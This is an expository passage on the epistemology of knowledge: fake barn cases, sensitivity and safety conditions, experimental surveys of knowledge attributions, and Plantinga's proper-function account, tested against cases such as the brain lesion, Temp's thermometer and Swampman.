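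An object that looks like a barn could be a fake anywhere, but the fronts nearby make that possibility relevant. Goldman asked whether it would still be relevant if the only fakes were in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there and was now gone. He saw two ways to approach such questions. On the first, the meaning of "know", together with Henry's circumstances, fixes which possibilities matter. On the second, it doesn't, and speakers tend to consider some possibilities and ignore others, depending partly on how likely they are and partly on what the speakers have just been discussing. Goldman leaned towards the second view but left the matter open. If that view is right, two people could disagree about Henry without either being mistaken.

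Goldman also noticed that being able to tell things apart may not be enough. Suppose that Sam cannot tell the twins apart until he hits his head in a fall. The blow changes how he recognises Judy, though he doesn't know it, and he will now take someone for Judy only if she has a mole over her left eye. On the same day, Judy happens to develop such a mole. Sam can now distinguish the twins, but Goldman doubted that he knows Judy when he sees her. Goldman therefore added that the person's tendency to form the belief must have an appropriate origin, but admitted that he could not say what made an origin appropriate. Henry does not have this problem, because he learnt to recognise barns in the usual way and only his surroundings are abnormal.

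### Sensitivity and safety among the fronts

Take Henry's belief "There is a barn in front of me", which he formed by looking.

1. For sensitivity, we need the nearest world where he looks and there is no barn in front of him. If the locals would have put up a front on the empty site, he sees the front and believes there is a barn, so his actual belief is insensitive. If the farmer would have kept the site as pasture, he sees grass and has no such belief, so his actual belief is sensitive.
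2. For safety, we need all the close worlds where he looks and believes that there is a barn in front of him. Had he set off ten minutes earlier, he would now be further down the road, looking at a front and believing the same thing. His belief is unsafe, whatever would have stood on this site.

In Goldman's story, Henry would mistake a front for a barn. But the story leaves open whether a front would have stood there if the barn hadn't, and sensitivity depends on that. Sensitivity is therefore a poor explanation of why the fronts matter, because a front two fields away is just as troubling when the barn's site would otherwise have been pasture.

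Safety has trouble if Henry's belief is instead "That is a barn", about this particular building. The building could not have been a papier-mâché front, any more than a wooden table could have been a block of ice. If the locals had put a front there, it would have been a different object. In every close world where Henry believes of this building that it is a barn, he is right, so his belief is safe. It also seems sensitive. If the building had not been a barn, its owners might have turned it into a house, and Henry would have noticed the windows.

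Henry is surely no closer to knowing when he thinks "That is a barn" than when he thinks "There is a barn in front of me". The difficulty is the same as with the boy who settled on 7 × 8 = 56 by tossing a coin. The remedy is also the same, which is to count similar beliefs the person could easily have formed, such as "That is a barn" about one of the fronts. Goldman's account already does this because it lets the object change.

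| Henry's belief | Sensitive? | Safe, if only this belief counts? | Safe, if similar beliefs count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a barn in front of me | depends on what would otherwise have stood there | no | no |
| That is a barn | yes | yes | no |

### Kripke's red barn

Saul Kripke used the fake barn case to object to Nozick's account of knowledge. He presented the objection at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in the 1980s, and the text circulated for years before it appeared as *Nozick on Knowledge* (2011). Suppose the builders can fake barns of other colours but not red ones. Peg looks at a real red barn in good light. If that barn had not been there, a yellow fake would have stood in its place.

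1. Peg believes that there is a red barn in front of her. In the nearest world where this is false, she sees a yellow front and doesn't believe that there is a red barn. Her belief is sensitive.
2. She also believes that there is a barn in front of her. In the nearest world where this is false, she sees the same yellow front and believes that it is a barn. This belief is insensitive.
3. So, if sensitivity decides the matter, she knows that there is a red barn but doesn't know that there is a barn.

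This is harder to accept than the result about brains in vats, where Nozick could at least say that the sceptic had raised a remote and peculiar possibility. *The Gettier Literature* (2007), a handout for a Harvard seminar, sums up the common reaction that the person knows both things or neither. The objection therefore doesn't depend on whether Henry knows, and the handout puts a question mark beside the verdict that he doesn't.

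Adams and Clarke, in *Toward Saving Nozick from Kripke*, reply that Peg knows both. They take her method to be going by the look of a red barn. If there were no barn, nothing would have that look, so she could not come to believe by this method that there was one. They answer the complaint that this defines methods too narrowly by arguing that sticklebacks have to detect a red dot to recognise their rivals in the mating season. They think Peg can have a method as narrow as the fish's.

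The fish example shows that narrow methods exist, but not that Peg is using one. If she would have said "barn" whatever the colour, the redness plays no part in her belief that there is a barn. Goldman's account then has the same problem as Nozick's. A yellow front is a perceptual equivalent of the red barn for the belief that something is a barn, because colour doesn't help to cause that belief, but it isn't one for the belief that something is a red barn.

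The rule for inference that Baumann found in Nozick offers a better defence. Suppose Peg believes that there is a red barn and deduces that there is a barn. Under Nozick's rule, whether she learns this by inference depends on whether she would still believe the premise if the conclusion were false. She would not, since she would be looking at something yellow. So Nozick can allow that she learns by inference that there is a barn. It is still odd that, on his account, someone who simply looks and thinks "a barn" doesn't know it, while someone beside her who thinks "a red barn, and therefore a barn" does.

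Topey takes the opposite view, that Peg's belief that there is a red barn happens to be sensitive but doesn't respond to the facts in the right way. On this view, she doesn't know even that there is a red barn. That fits the reaction that she knows both that there is a red barn and that there is a barn, or knows neither. But Topey must then explain what is wrong with her response to a building that is plainly both red and a barn.

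This dispute also affects safety theorists. Peg could easily have mistaken a yellow front for a barn, but she could not easily have been wrong about a red one. If her method is just looking, her belief that there is a red barn is safe and her belief that there is a barn is not. Safety theorists can avoid this result with Williamson's rule that the method for a conclusion includes the method for its premises, but that is also a claim about methods. With the fronts so close by, the results of both conditions depend on how one describes what Peg is doing.

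### Distance, number and route

Goldman's question about Sweden can be extended to fakes at other distances. If the only fake barn in the world is in another country, hardly anyone will doubt that Henry knows. If every other barn on his road is a fake, many people will. In the cases between these, how far away the fakes are is a bad guide to whether he knows. Suppose that five hundred fronts stand just over the hill, on a film studio's private land behind a locked gate. They are near Henry, but he could not easily have ended up looking at one. Now suppose instead that there is only one front in the county, that it stands beside the real barn, and that Henry happened to glance left instead of right. This one fake seems to threaten his knowledge more than the five hundred did, because he could easily have looked at it instead of the barn.

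A safety theorist should expect this, since closeness between possible worlds is not geographic distance. But changing the route also causes trouble for safety. Suppose that Henry tosses a coin at breakfast to choose between driving through a county full of fake barns and one that has never had any. The coin sends him to the county without fakes, where he sees a barn. If it had landed the other way, he would now be looking at a fake and believing it was a barn. It is hard to think of a smaller change than a different coin toss, so safety seems to imply that Henry doesn't know he is seeing a barn. But that is hard to believe when the county has no fakes.

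A safety theorist might answer that the relevant worlds must share the conditions in which Henry formed his belief, including the county. But someone else can insist that these worlds must also share the stretch of road, which would exclude the worlds where he left ten minutes earlier and make his belief safe in Goldman's original case.

In *The Real Guide to Fake Barns*, Hawthorne and Gendler (2005) catalogue variations on the case. They suggest that the concept of knowledge, before certain philosophical traditions shaped it, may never have yielded "any stable negative verdict" even on the original. This is a stronger claim than that the boundary of knowledge is vague, because a vague boundary still allows clear cases on both sides, and Hawthorne and Gendler doubt that the standard example is one of them. If they are right, the example is weak evidence for safety.

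### Environmental luck and competence

Philosophers who agree about what Henry could easily have believed still disagree about whether he knows. Pritchard thinks that he doesn't, and that the case involves a different kind of luck from Gettier's. Smith's belief was true only because Brown happened to be in Barcelona, which had nothing to do with Smith's evidence about Jones's Ford. Henry sees the barn without interference, but his surroundings could easily have misled him. Pritchard calls this environmental luck.

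Pritchard explains the difference with an archer, Archie, who picks one target from a row and skilfully hits it. Unknown to Archie, an invisible force field would have repelled his arrow from every other target in the row. He was lucky in his choice, but the hit is still his achievement. Pritchard says the same of Henry, whose belief is true because he sees well. He concludes that a person can get something right through his own ability without knowing it, so knowledge also requires safety.

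Sosa accepts the comparison with archery but draws a different conclusion. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. A shot can be apt even though the archer could easily have missed, perhaps because a gust of wind very nearly sprang up. Sosa holds that beliefs work the same way. A belief is apt if it is true because of the person's competence, and an apt belief is a basic kind of knowledge, which he calls animal knowledge. Christoph Kelp pairs Henry's case with that of someone who reads a clock that very nearly stopped, since nothing actually goes wrong in either case.

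In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), Sosa uses his own test case, in which an observer sees a surface that looks red in seemingly ordinary light. A joker controls both the colour of the surface and the light. He shows a red surface under white light, but he could just as easily have shown a white surface under red light, which would have looked the same. The observer's belief that the surface is red is therefore unsafe, but he formed it by using good colour vision in the conditions in which it works. Sosa concludes that the belief is apt and that the observer has animal knowledge. The observer lacks a higher kind of knowledge, which requires an apt grasp that his belief is apt. He assumes that the light is normal, and because the joker controls it, he is right about that only by luck.

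Closure makes this view uncomfortable. If the observer knows that the surface is red, he can deduce that it is not a white surface under red light. Most people would resist saying that he knows this, because he has not checked the light and the joker could easily have changed it. Henry could likewise deduce that he is not looking at a papier-mâché front. Sosa cannot reply that such possibilities are remote, as a safety theorist can about vats. He can say that the deduction gives only animal knowledge, which does not require the person to be able to check. Whether that is a good answer depends on how much of the ordinary meaning of "know" animal knowledge preserves.

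Unlike Pritchard and Sosa, John Greco and Alan Millar hold that Henry has no ability to recognise barns in this district, so his success there is not due to one. García Rodríguez (2018), in *Fake Barns and Our Epistemological Theorizing*, traces the disagreement to an ambiguity in what it means to be able to tell barns from other things. It could mean telling them from cows, tractors and silos, which Henry can do, or telling them from barn fronts as well, which he cannot. García Rodríguez compares Henry to Diego, an art student who passes an examination in distinguishing Velázquez's paintings from those of Goya and Murillo. Diego has a real ability, even if a good forgery of a Velázquez would fool him. On this view Henry's belief is true through the first ability but not the second, and his knowledge that there is a barn ahead is limited accordingly.

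Paulson (2023), in *First-Class and Coach-Class Knowledge*, also looks for a middle verdict, but in terms of reasons. A fact that a person is unaware of can undermine his reasons without making him less reasonable. Paulson distinguishes foreground reasons, here how the barn looks, from background assumptions, presumably including the assumption that things in the area that look like barns are barns. The facts undermine Henry's background assumptions but not his foreground reasons, so he has what Paulson calls coach-class knowledge. Paulson uses this distinction to explain why people are less sure about fake barns than about Gettier's own cases, in which the facts undermine the foreground reasons themselves.

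These compromises explain the mixed reactions well. But if there are two grades of knowledge, Henry's unsafe belief can have the lower one, so safety can be necessary at most for the higher. García Rodríguez's version also brings back the problem of describing methods, because whether Henry knows depends on which class of look-alikes one has in mind, and nothing about Henry determines which class is the right one.

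### What people say when asked

Philosophers often present the verdict that Henry doesn't know as what "we" think. Colaço and colleagues tested this on 234 people in the streets of New Brunswick, New Jersey, and in parks in New York City. Their story uses houses instead of barns. Gerald is driving with his son through an area where a tornado has destroyed most of the buildings, and the townspeople have put up house fronts to keep tourists coming. He points out a real cow and a real house. In one version he has just arrived and has seen no fronts, and in the other he has already passed many. Each participant read one version and rated whether Gerald knew that he had seen the cow, or the house, from 0 ("Doesn't Know") to 6 ("Knows"). The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the story, which left 169.

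| Average rating | Asked about the cow | Asked about the house |
|---|---|---|
| Gerald has seen no fronts yet | 5.05 | 4.11 |
| Gerald has already passed many fronts | 5.19 | 4.51 |
| Participants aged 30 or under, both versions | 4.93 | 4.89 |
| Participants over 30, both versions | 5.34 | 3.64 |

People were less ready to credit Gerald with knowledge of the house than of the cow, but the average was above the midpoint in both versions. Whether he had already passed many fronts made no detectable difference. This comparison did not test the effect of the number of fronts around him, since the area was equally full of them in both versions.

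The most striking result was that younger participants hardly distinguished the house from the cow, while older ones were much less sure about the house. Colaço and colleagues speculated that older people might be more averse to risk, might more often have found that they didn't know what they thought they knew, or might be less inclined to assume that what seems to be knowledge is knowledge.

Other researchers could not repeat the effect. Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm (2021), in *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation*, list failed attempts by Hamid Seyedsayamdost, John Turri and Joshua Knobe, and add their own. They recruited 428 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave them the version in which Gerald has already passed many fronts. Of the 348 left after exclusions, 65.8 per cent said that Gerald knew he had seen a real house. The figure was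 the same for the younger and older halves of the sample, and the 73 participants aged 50 or more did not differ significantly from the rest. With this many older participants, the failure to find an effect is good evidence against one. Women were more likely than men to say that he knew, at 72.2 against 59.8 per cent, and nobody has a good explanation. The women described themselves as less willing to take risks, which on the original speculation should have made them more cautious about attributing knowledge.

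The researchers also showed some participants a picture of the scene, to test whether people without philosophical training fill in the story wrongly. Of those who read only the text, 75.6 per cent correctly answered that Gerald had seen a real house, compared with 91.4 per cent of those who also saw the picture. But among those who understood the story, the picture made no difference to whether they thought he knew. So confusion about the facts of the case probably doesn't explain why these participants disagreed with most philosophers.

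Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw (2015), in *Knowledge and Luck*, compared a case like Henry's with clearer ones. In their story an ecologist, Darrel, sees an animal through binoculars and notes that there is at least one red speckled ground squirrel in the area. The 135 participants each read one of three endings and chose whether Darrel "knows" this or "only believes" it.

| Ending | Chose "knows" |
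|---|---|
| He is looking at the squirrel, and there are no look-alikes | 81 per cent |
| He is looking at the squirrel, but similar-looking prairie dogs have invaded the area | 67 per cent |
| He is looking at one of the prairie dogs | 16 per cent |

The difference between the first two endings was not statistically significant, but with about 45 people reading each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The prairie dogs are also a milder threat than Goldman's fronts, because the story doesn't say that Darrel was more likely to see one than a squirrel. The wide gap between the last two endings is the firmer result. It suggests that people care much more about whether someone has detected the thing in question than about whether he might have been fooled.

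Some philosophers expected people to stop attributing knowledge in fake-barn cases if the person had already been fooled repeatedly. Turri (2017), in *Knowledge attributions in iterated fake barn cases*, tested this with someone who misidentifies several fakes before correctly identifying a real item. People still tended to say that she knew. Turri found some evidence that the fakes kept her earlier mistakes from counting against her, perhaps by explaining those mistakes without any fault in her ability. He concludes that people judge knowledge by ability, which fits Sosa's account better than Pritchard's.

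But the verdicts aren't entirely stable. Colaço and colleagues describe an experiment by Jennifer Wright in which most people credited the person with knowledge right after an unclear case, but only a minority did after a clear case of scientific knowledge or of ignorance. In Wright's story every barn but one was a fake, so the person's luck may also have been more obvious.

It is also somewhat unclear what people mean by their answers. Bergenholtz and colleagues asked 225 of their participants whether Gerald knew that he had seen *more than one* real house. He had seen only one, so he could not have known this, but 29.3 per cent said that he did. Some of them may think that a person knows whatever seems true to him. Others may have put themselves in Gerald's place and reported what he would say. Either way, some of the 65.8 per cent who said that he knew about the real house were probably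 not using "know" as philosophers do, for whom nobody can know a falsehood. This can't be the whole explanation, since only 16 per cent made a similar judgement about Darrel and the prairie dog.

These results undermine one common use of the case, which is to argue that knowledge requires safety because everybody can see that Henry doesn't know. People don't agree that he doesn't. Even for philosophers there isn't firm evidence of agreement, since Colaço and colleagues knew of no study showing that most of them share the negative verdict. William Lycan, Stephen Hetherington and Turri think that Henry knows. The old analysis of knowledge is still in trouble, because Gettier's own cases against it don't involve fake barns.

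But a majority opinion doesn't settle whether Henry knows. People might be overlooking how easily he could have been wrong, just as they might overlook a flaw in an argument, and a good theory of knowledge could give them reason to change their minds. The surveys also don't resolve García Rodríguez's ambiguity, because none of them asked whether Gerald knew that the house was not a front. Someone who said that he knew it was a house might well have hesitated to say that he knew this too.

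## Broken faculties that hit on the truth

Henry sees well in a misleading district, whereas an older example involves faulty hearing in an ordinary place. An ageing forest ranger lives in a mountain cottage with wind chimes outside the kitchen window, and he has always relied on their sound to tell when the wind is blowing. His hearing has faded without his noticing, and he can no longer hear the chimes, but he sometimes hallucinates their sound. One day he hallucinates it while the chimes really are ringing, and he correctly believes that the wind is blowing. Chisholm told this story and credited it to the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong.

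The ranger doesn't know that the wind is blowing, and both conditions explain why. His hallucinations have nothing to do with the weather. If the air had been still, he would have had this hallucination and formed the same belief, so his belief is not sensitive. He could also easily have had it on a calm day and been wrong, so his belief is not safe. Both verdicts hold whether we describe his method as listening for the chimes or as trusting that particular ringing in his ears.

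In *Proper Functionalism*, Boyce and Plantinga instead use the ranger to argue against the view that knowledge is true belief that is reasonable from the person's own point of view, in surroundings that don't mislead. The ranger's belief is reasonable, and nothing is wrong with the wind or the chimes. The fault is in him, so they conclude that knowledge requires faculties that work properly. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* points out, another possible explanation is that nothing reliably connects what he seems to hear with the wind. To separate the two explanations, we need a malfunction that reliably leads to the truth. Suppose the drop in air pressure that brings the wind also sets off the ringing in his ears. His belief could then be both sensitive and safe, though he would still be deaf to the chimes.

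### The brain lesion

Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher, devised a neater case, which he repeats in *Why We Need Proper Function* (1993). A rare brain lesion always comes with several processes that produce beliefs. Most of them make the victim believe absurd falsehoods, but one makes him believe that he has a brain lesion. A man with this lesion therefore believes that he has one, though he has noticed no symptoms and no doctor has told him about it. We can even suppose that he has plenty of evidence that he is healthy, which the lesion stops him from taking into account.

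His belief that he has a lesion is true, and not by coincidence, but he surely doesn't know it. Goldman's causal theory can't explain this, because the lesion itself causes the belief. Whether sensitivity and safety can explain it depends on how we describe his method.

1. Suppose first that his method is the particular process that makes him believe he has a lesion. Without a lesion he would have no such process, so he would not believe this by that method. His belief is sensitive. If we put the method in the "if" part of the condition, as Nozick did, the belief passes for a stranger reason. Nobody can use this process without having a lesion, and on the standard account a counterfactual whose "if" part is impossible counts as true.
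2. Adherence doesn't help either. It excluded the person in the tank because the operators could have given him any belief they liked, but this sort of lesion always produces this belief.
3. His belief is also safe, because he has a lesion in every world where the process makes him believe that he has one.
4. Now suppose that his method is believing whatever the lesion makes him believe. If safety concerns only the belief that he has a lesion, nothing changes. But if it covers every belief he might form by this method, as in Pritchard's later version, his belief is unsafe, because most of the others are false.

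| What the lesion produces | Method | Sensitive? | Safe, if only this belief counts? | Safe, if all the method's beliefs count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| many beliefs, mostly false | the process behind this belief | yes | yes | yes |
| many beliefs, mostly false | believing whatever the lesion makes him believe | yes | yes | no |
| this belief only | either | yes | yes | yes |

Only one cell in the last three columns gives the right verdict, and the definition of safety provides no reason to choose the broad method that leads to it. This is the generality problem again. The last row is worse for safety, because the choice of method doesn't matter there. Plantinga mentions that a lesion might cause just the one belief. A man with that lesion has fewer crazy beliefs than the first man, but he doesn't know what is wrong with his brain either.

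### Picking numbers at random

In another of Plantinga's cases, a burst of cosmic rays damages a man's brain. Whenever he hears the word "prime", he comes to believe, of a number chosen at random from those below 100,000, that it is not prime. Somebody says that prime rib is her favourite dish, and he becomes convinced that 637 is not a prime number. He is right, since 637 = 7 × 91. (Plantinga's own example of a true belief was that 631 is not prime, but 631 is prime.)

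The malfunction has a good record, because most numbers aren't prime:

- There are 99,999 whole numbers from 1 to 99,999.
- Of these, 9,592 are prime, which leaves 90,407 that are not.
- 90,407 ÷ 99,999 ≈ 0.904, so about 90 per cent of the beliefs he forms in this way are true.

If a true belief is knowledge whenever it comes from a method that is right nine times out of ten, then the man knows that 637 is not prime. His belief could not have been false, so it is also sensitive, and safe by Sosa's definition, like the belief of the boy who tossed a coin to decide what 7 × 8 was. Global safety does better, because the man could just as easily have landed on 641, which is prime, and believed that it was not.

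The verdict therefore depends on the remaining ten per cent, which is easy to remove. Suppose the rays had left him choosing only from the even numbers above 2. None of these is prime, so his malfunction could never give him a false belief. He hears about the prime rib and becomes convinced that 638 is not prime, without considering that it is even. His belief now satisfies every version of safety, but he still doesn't seem to know that 638 is not prime.

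### A thermometer that the room obeys

The case of Temp led Pritchard himself to think that safety was not enough for knowledge. As Mortini (2023) describes it in *Etiological proper function and the safety condition*, Temp forms beliefs about the temperature by reading a broken thermometer. A hidden helper, in this version a guardian angel, controls the heating and makes the room match whatever the thermometer shows, both in the actual world and in all the nearby ones.

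Every belief that Temp forms in this way is true, and none of them could easily have been false, so they satisfy even global safety. It is less clear whether they are sensitive. Suppose that the thermometer reads 20 degrees and the room is at 20. If the room had not been at 20, either the thermometer would have shown something else or the helper would have made a mistake. If the helper hardly ever makes mistakes, the first possibility may be closer, and then Temp's belief is sensitive. This argument, like Wallbridge's defence of Ernie's belief about the rubbish chute, requires letting the past be different.

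The trouble seems to be that the room's temperature follows the thermometer, when the thermometer is supposed to follow the temperature. The safety condition can't distinguish these cases, because it depends only on whether belief and fact match in the close worlds, and they match equally well whichever one follows the other.

Pritchard therefore added an ability requirement. On his 2012 account, which Boyce and Moon quote in *An Explanationist Defense of Proper Functionalism*, a person knows something only if her belief is true and safe, and her own cognitive abilities deserve a significant share of the credit for this. Temp is good at reading a dial, but the helper deserves the credit for the dial matching the room's temperature. A lesion and a burst of cosmic rays are not abilities, so the requirement excludes those cases too.

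### What makes something an ability?

It is less obvious why a lesion is not an ability. If an ability were any reliable tendency to be right about something, the man with the lesion would have one, since anyone with his sort of lesion correctly believes that he has a lesion. Sosa faced the same difficulty. He suggested that a belief has the standing needed for knowledge only if a faculty produced it, and that a lesion isn't a faculty, but he put off defining "faculty".

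Plantinga agrees that a lesion is not a faculty. He thinks this is because faculties such as sight, memory and digestion can work properly or malfunction, while a lesion can do neither, since there is nothing it is supposed to do. If that is the difference, anyone who says knowledge requires a faculty is already relying on the idea of proper function.

Sosa had hoped to use a thinner notion of proper function, on which a faculty works properly if it promotes true belief. Plantinga replies with a drunk whose misfiring faculties give him, at random, the belief that the Pope is in Barcelona, which happens to be true. If a faculty works properly whenever it produces a true belief, the drunk's faculties are working properly. One could instead require that most of the beliefs a faculty produces be true. But if a man hallucinates only twice in his life, seeing pink rats on his bed each time, his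 eyes meet this requirement even during the hallucinations.

A reliabilist can answer that the faculty must be reliable in the condition it is in on that occasion. A drunk's faculty is not, so this reply deals with the pink rats case. Plantinga responds that to tell whether a faculty is reliable on one occasion, we have to look at the beliefs it would produce in nearby worlds, and that the lesion passes this test. Safety and reliability on the occasion are therefore nearly the same condition, and neither rules out the lesion by itself.

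### Plantinga's four conditions

Plantinga's word for whatever has to be added to true belief, in sufficient amount, to make it knowledge is "warrant". As a first approximation, he says that a belief has warrant if

1. the faculties that produce it are working properly,
2. they are working in the sort of environment that suits their design,
3. the purpose of the relevant part of that design is to produce true beliefs, and
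4. the design is a good one, so that beliefs formed in accordance with it, in that environment, are very likely to be true.

The more firmly the person holds such a belief, the more warrant it has.

Plantinga uses "design" to mean whatever determines how a thing is supposed to respond in various circumstances, and for what purpose. This is the sense in which a doctor says that a heart should beat about seventy times a minute. Plantinga believes that God designed human faculties, and argues that natural selection alone could not have given them functions. But he keeps that argument separate from his theory of knowledge, and other defenders of proper function, such as Ruth Millikan and Peter Graham, explain functions by natural selection.

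Each of the last three conditions covers a way a faculty can work as it is supposed to and still not give knowledge. The second covers creatures in an environment very unlike the one their faculties suit. The third covers faculties that serve some purpose other than getting at the truth. Boyce and Moon imagine a parent at a basketball game who is sure, correctly, that someone has fouled his daughter, although nobody could see the incident clearly. His brain is working normally, since parents are normally biased in this way, but the bias is not there to get at the truth. The fourth covers faculties that are badly designed. Boyce and Plantinga imagine a well-meaning but incompetent angel who creates thinkers that work exactly as the angel intended but believe almost nothing but nonsense.

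The ranger, the man with the lesion and the man who picks numbers all fail the first condition. This condition also makes Goldman's requirement that an ability have an appropriate origin somewhat more specific. Plantinga could say that Sam, who recognises Judy by her mole only because of a blow to the head, no longer recognises people in the way he is supposed to.

Temp is harder to exclude, because his eyes and his reasoning work, and he is in a room on Earth. The same is true of the woman who looks at the stopped clock. In *Respondeo*, Plantinga accepts that his four conditions are not enough for knowledge, because of a case that combines examples from several of his critics. He parks his Chevrolet van at work, and while he is in his office a runaway gravel truck destroys it. He has just won another Chevrolet van in a competition but hasn't yet heard. When asked what he drives, he says,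 truthfully, that he owns a Chevrolet van. All his faculties are working in the environment that suits them.

Plantinga had tried to exclude such cases. He thought some parts of our design serve the truth only indirectly. A straight stick looks bent in water, for example, because a visual system free of such errors might need a brain too big to carry around. He proposed that knowledge can't come from these parts. But as Peter Klein pointed out, the belief about the van comes from the same part of the believer's design whether or not the truck hits the van. Plantinga then distinguished the general environment, with its light, air and other people, from the mini-environment, the detailed circumstances in which someone forms a particular belief, such as the wrecked van, the stopped clock or any fake barns nearby. For the belief to be knowledge, the mini-environment must be favourable, meaning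 that this use of the person's faculties can be counted on to give a true belief there.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plantinga became dissatisfied with his early attempts to define "favourable". Graham (2023), in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, reads him as requiring, in effect, that the belief be safe. If that is right, Plantinga needs safety to handle the stopped clock, just as safety theorists need something further to handle the lesion.

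### Safety defined by function

Mortini combines the two ideas in one definition. On this account, a belief is safe if and only if it remains true in most of the close worlds where the person forms it

- by the same properly functioning method, and
- in the same environment, which must be appropriate for that method.

On this account, a thing's function depends on its history. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but they spread because they pumped blood, so their function is to pump blood, not to make a noise. Likewise, a method has the function of producing true beliefs if it exists today because it produced them in the past. An environment is appropriate if it is sufficiently like those in which the method acquired its function.

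This version of safety is meant to fill the gaps that others leave. A method's function determines which of the beliefs it produces count toward safety, so a calculator must be right about a range of simple sums and eyesight about a range of visible things. Paige's broken calculator fails at its function, so her belief that 12 × 13 = 156 is unsafe. A lesion has no function, so it isn't the right kind of method even if everything it makes its victim believe is true. Thermometers acquired their function in rooms without guardian angels, so Temp, whose room has one, is in an inappropriate environment.

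It is doubtful, though, that the verdicts still depend much on closeness between worlds. If we hold Temp's circumstances fixed, including the helper, all his beliefs stay true. Mortini reaches the right verdict only by turning to worlds without the helper. For the stopped clock, Mortini does the opposite, keeping the fault fixed to show that the person could easily have been wrong. In both cases something isn't working as it should or where it should, and we can see that without considering other worlds. Mortini acknowledges that the definition departs from the ordinary meaning of "safe" and gives no sure way to tell appropriate environments from inappropriate ones.

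Mortini also discusses a faulty instrument that still seems to give knowledge. Its first part measures height in nanometres, its second rounds the result to the nearest millimetre, and its third displays only a rough description, such as "high". The second part is faulty and can be wrong by up to a metre. Anna points the instrument at a mountain, it reads "high", and she seems to know that the mountain is high. Mortini replies that the third part is working and that Anna relies on it only for a rough answer. But the third part uses the second part's wrong figure. The answer is still right because an error of a metre can't make a mountain low. That is a fact about what could easily have happened, and ordinary safety captures it without mentioning functions.

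### Built-in habits and lucky faults

Feldman challenged both Plantinga's claim that proper function and the other conditions are enough for warrant and his claim that warrant requires proper function. In the first challenge, he changes only the origin of the man's habit of picking numbers, from cosmic rays to an intelligent designer. The designer gives the man a faculty that makes him believe, whenever he hears "prime", that some random number is not prime. The faculty works properly, its purpose is to produce true beliefs, and it is right about 90 per cent of the time in the environment that suits it. All four of Plantinga's conditions are met, yet the man's beliefs seem no more warranted than before.

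In *Another Counterexample to Plantinga's Proper Functionalism*, the philosophy blogger exapologist (2010) defends this objection against a commenter, Mike Almeida. Almeida imagines dying and hearing from the Holy Spirit that such an ability had been a deliberate gift. He wouldn't reply that his beliefs had lacked warrant, because he would have learnt that their truth was no coincidence. Exapologist can't accept this, because hearing about prime rib has nothing to do with the number 637, unlike seeing a tree, which has something to do with trees.

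Plantinga has a better reply if he also requires safety, because even with a designer the man could easily have picked a prime. Mortini's definition gives this result less readily, since it requires truth only in *most* of the relevant worlds, and nine in ten counts as most. No version of safety helps Plantinga if the designer limits the man to even numbers. He can then only say that the design is not good, although it never leads to error. He allows that there may be more to a good design than reliability, but leaves that for future work.

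The other difficulty Feldman raises is that a malfunction can be an improvement. In his example, Drs Frank and Stein build a creature called Igor and carelessly give him a tendency to generalise from a single example. A lesion then makes him look for several examples first. He now reasons as careful people do, and seems to learn things that way, but he is not working as his makers designed him to. Feldman also mentions twins, described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who apparently saw at a glance that 111 matches had fallen on the floor.

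Plantinga replies that the twins' gift need not be a malfunction. Mozart could hear a complex piece of music complete in his head and then write it down, and nobody calls that a fault. The twins may likewise have a slightly different design from the rest of us. But then we need a way to tell an unusual design from a fault, and we may count the twins' gift as part of their design just because it gets the number of matches right. If so, we are using reliability to decide what counts as proper function. Plantinga's reply also doesn't work for Igor, because we know what Frank and Stein intended.

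Boyce and Moon concede that some malfunctions are harmless. A drug might stop a man's eyelids from closing as they should when he is falling asleep, so he sees on the clock that it is midnight. He knows the time, partly because of the malfunction. They therefore require only that *some* of the faculties behind a belief work properly, and that the good design of those faculties explain why the belief is true.

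Boyce and Moon test their view on a case of Jeff Tolly's. Blows to the eye sockets leave Liz able to distinguish twice as many shades of colour as anyone else, and she forms accurate beliefs about them. Boyce and Moon think that whether these beliefs are knowledge depends on how her colour vision improved. If the blows let more information through and her brain adapted to it, as healthy brains do, then she knows. If the blows also rewired her brain at random, and the new wiring happened to represent colours accurately, then she doesn't know, even though her beliefs are safe and sensitive. Igor's lesion looks more like the random rewiring.

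To support the second verdict, they compare Liz to Gloria, who relies on a clock. Gloria's sister takes the clock off the wall, spins its hands as a prank, and hangs it back up without looking. The clock still runs, and by luck its hands have landed on the right time. Gloria comes in a moment later, looks at the clock, and correctly believes that it is almost noon. She doesn't know this, since her sister could easily have spun the hands a little further. Now suppose that Gloria first looks at the clock three hours later. It would be odd if she knew the time then, when she wouldn't have known it at noon. Yet the clock is right in every close world that shares our past until shortly before she looks. Her belief is unsafe only if we also count worlds where the spin ended differently.

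The clock case shows that safety has to take some account of the past, but Liz's case differs from Gloria's. An ordinary clock counts forward from wherever somebody set its hands and doesn't detect the time, so one lucky setting affects every later reading. Liz's eyes take in new light each time she looks, and if an object were a slightly different shade, she would see a different shade. A closer comparison is a clock that sets itself by radio signal. Suppose its receiver is broken and the sister's rough handling happens to repair it. The repair is luck, but from then on the clock corrects itself every hour, and Gloria can surely learn the time from it.

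### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, rearranges the tree's molecules into an exact duplicate of his body. The duplicate, Swampman, behaves just as Davidson would have. Davidson was interested in whether such a creature could have thoughts at all, but Sosa used the case against Plantinga. If Swampman looks at a tree and believes that there is a tree there, he seems to know it, even though neither a designer nor natural selection has given his eyes a function. Unlike Igor, he isn't malfunctioning, because there is no way he is supposed to work.

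Plantinga doubts that a thinking being could come into existence by chance. But he asks why such a being, if it did, couldn't have a design from the start. Swampman could get drunk or have a heart attack, and we would naturally say that something had gone wrong with him. Boyce and Moon use a dilemma of James Taylor's to explain the danger in this reply. If functions need neither a designer nor a history, it is hard to see how Plantinga's view differs from reliabilism.

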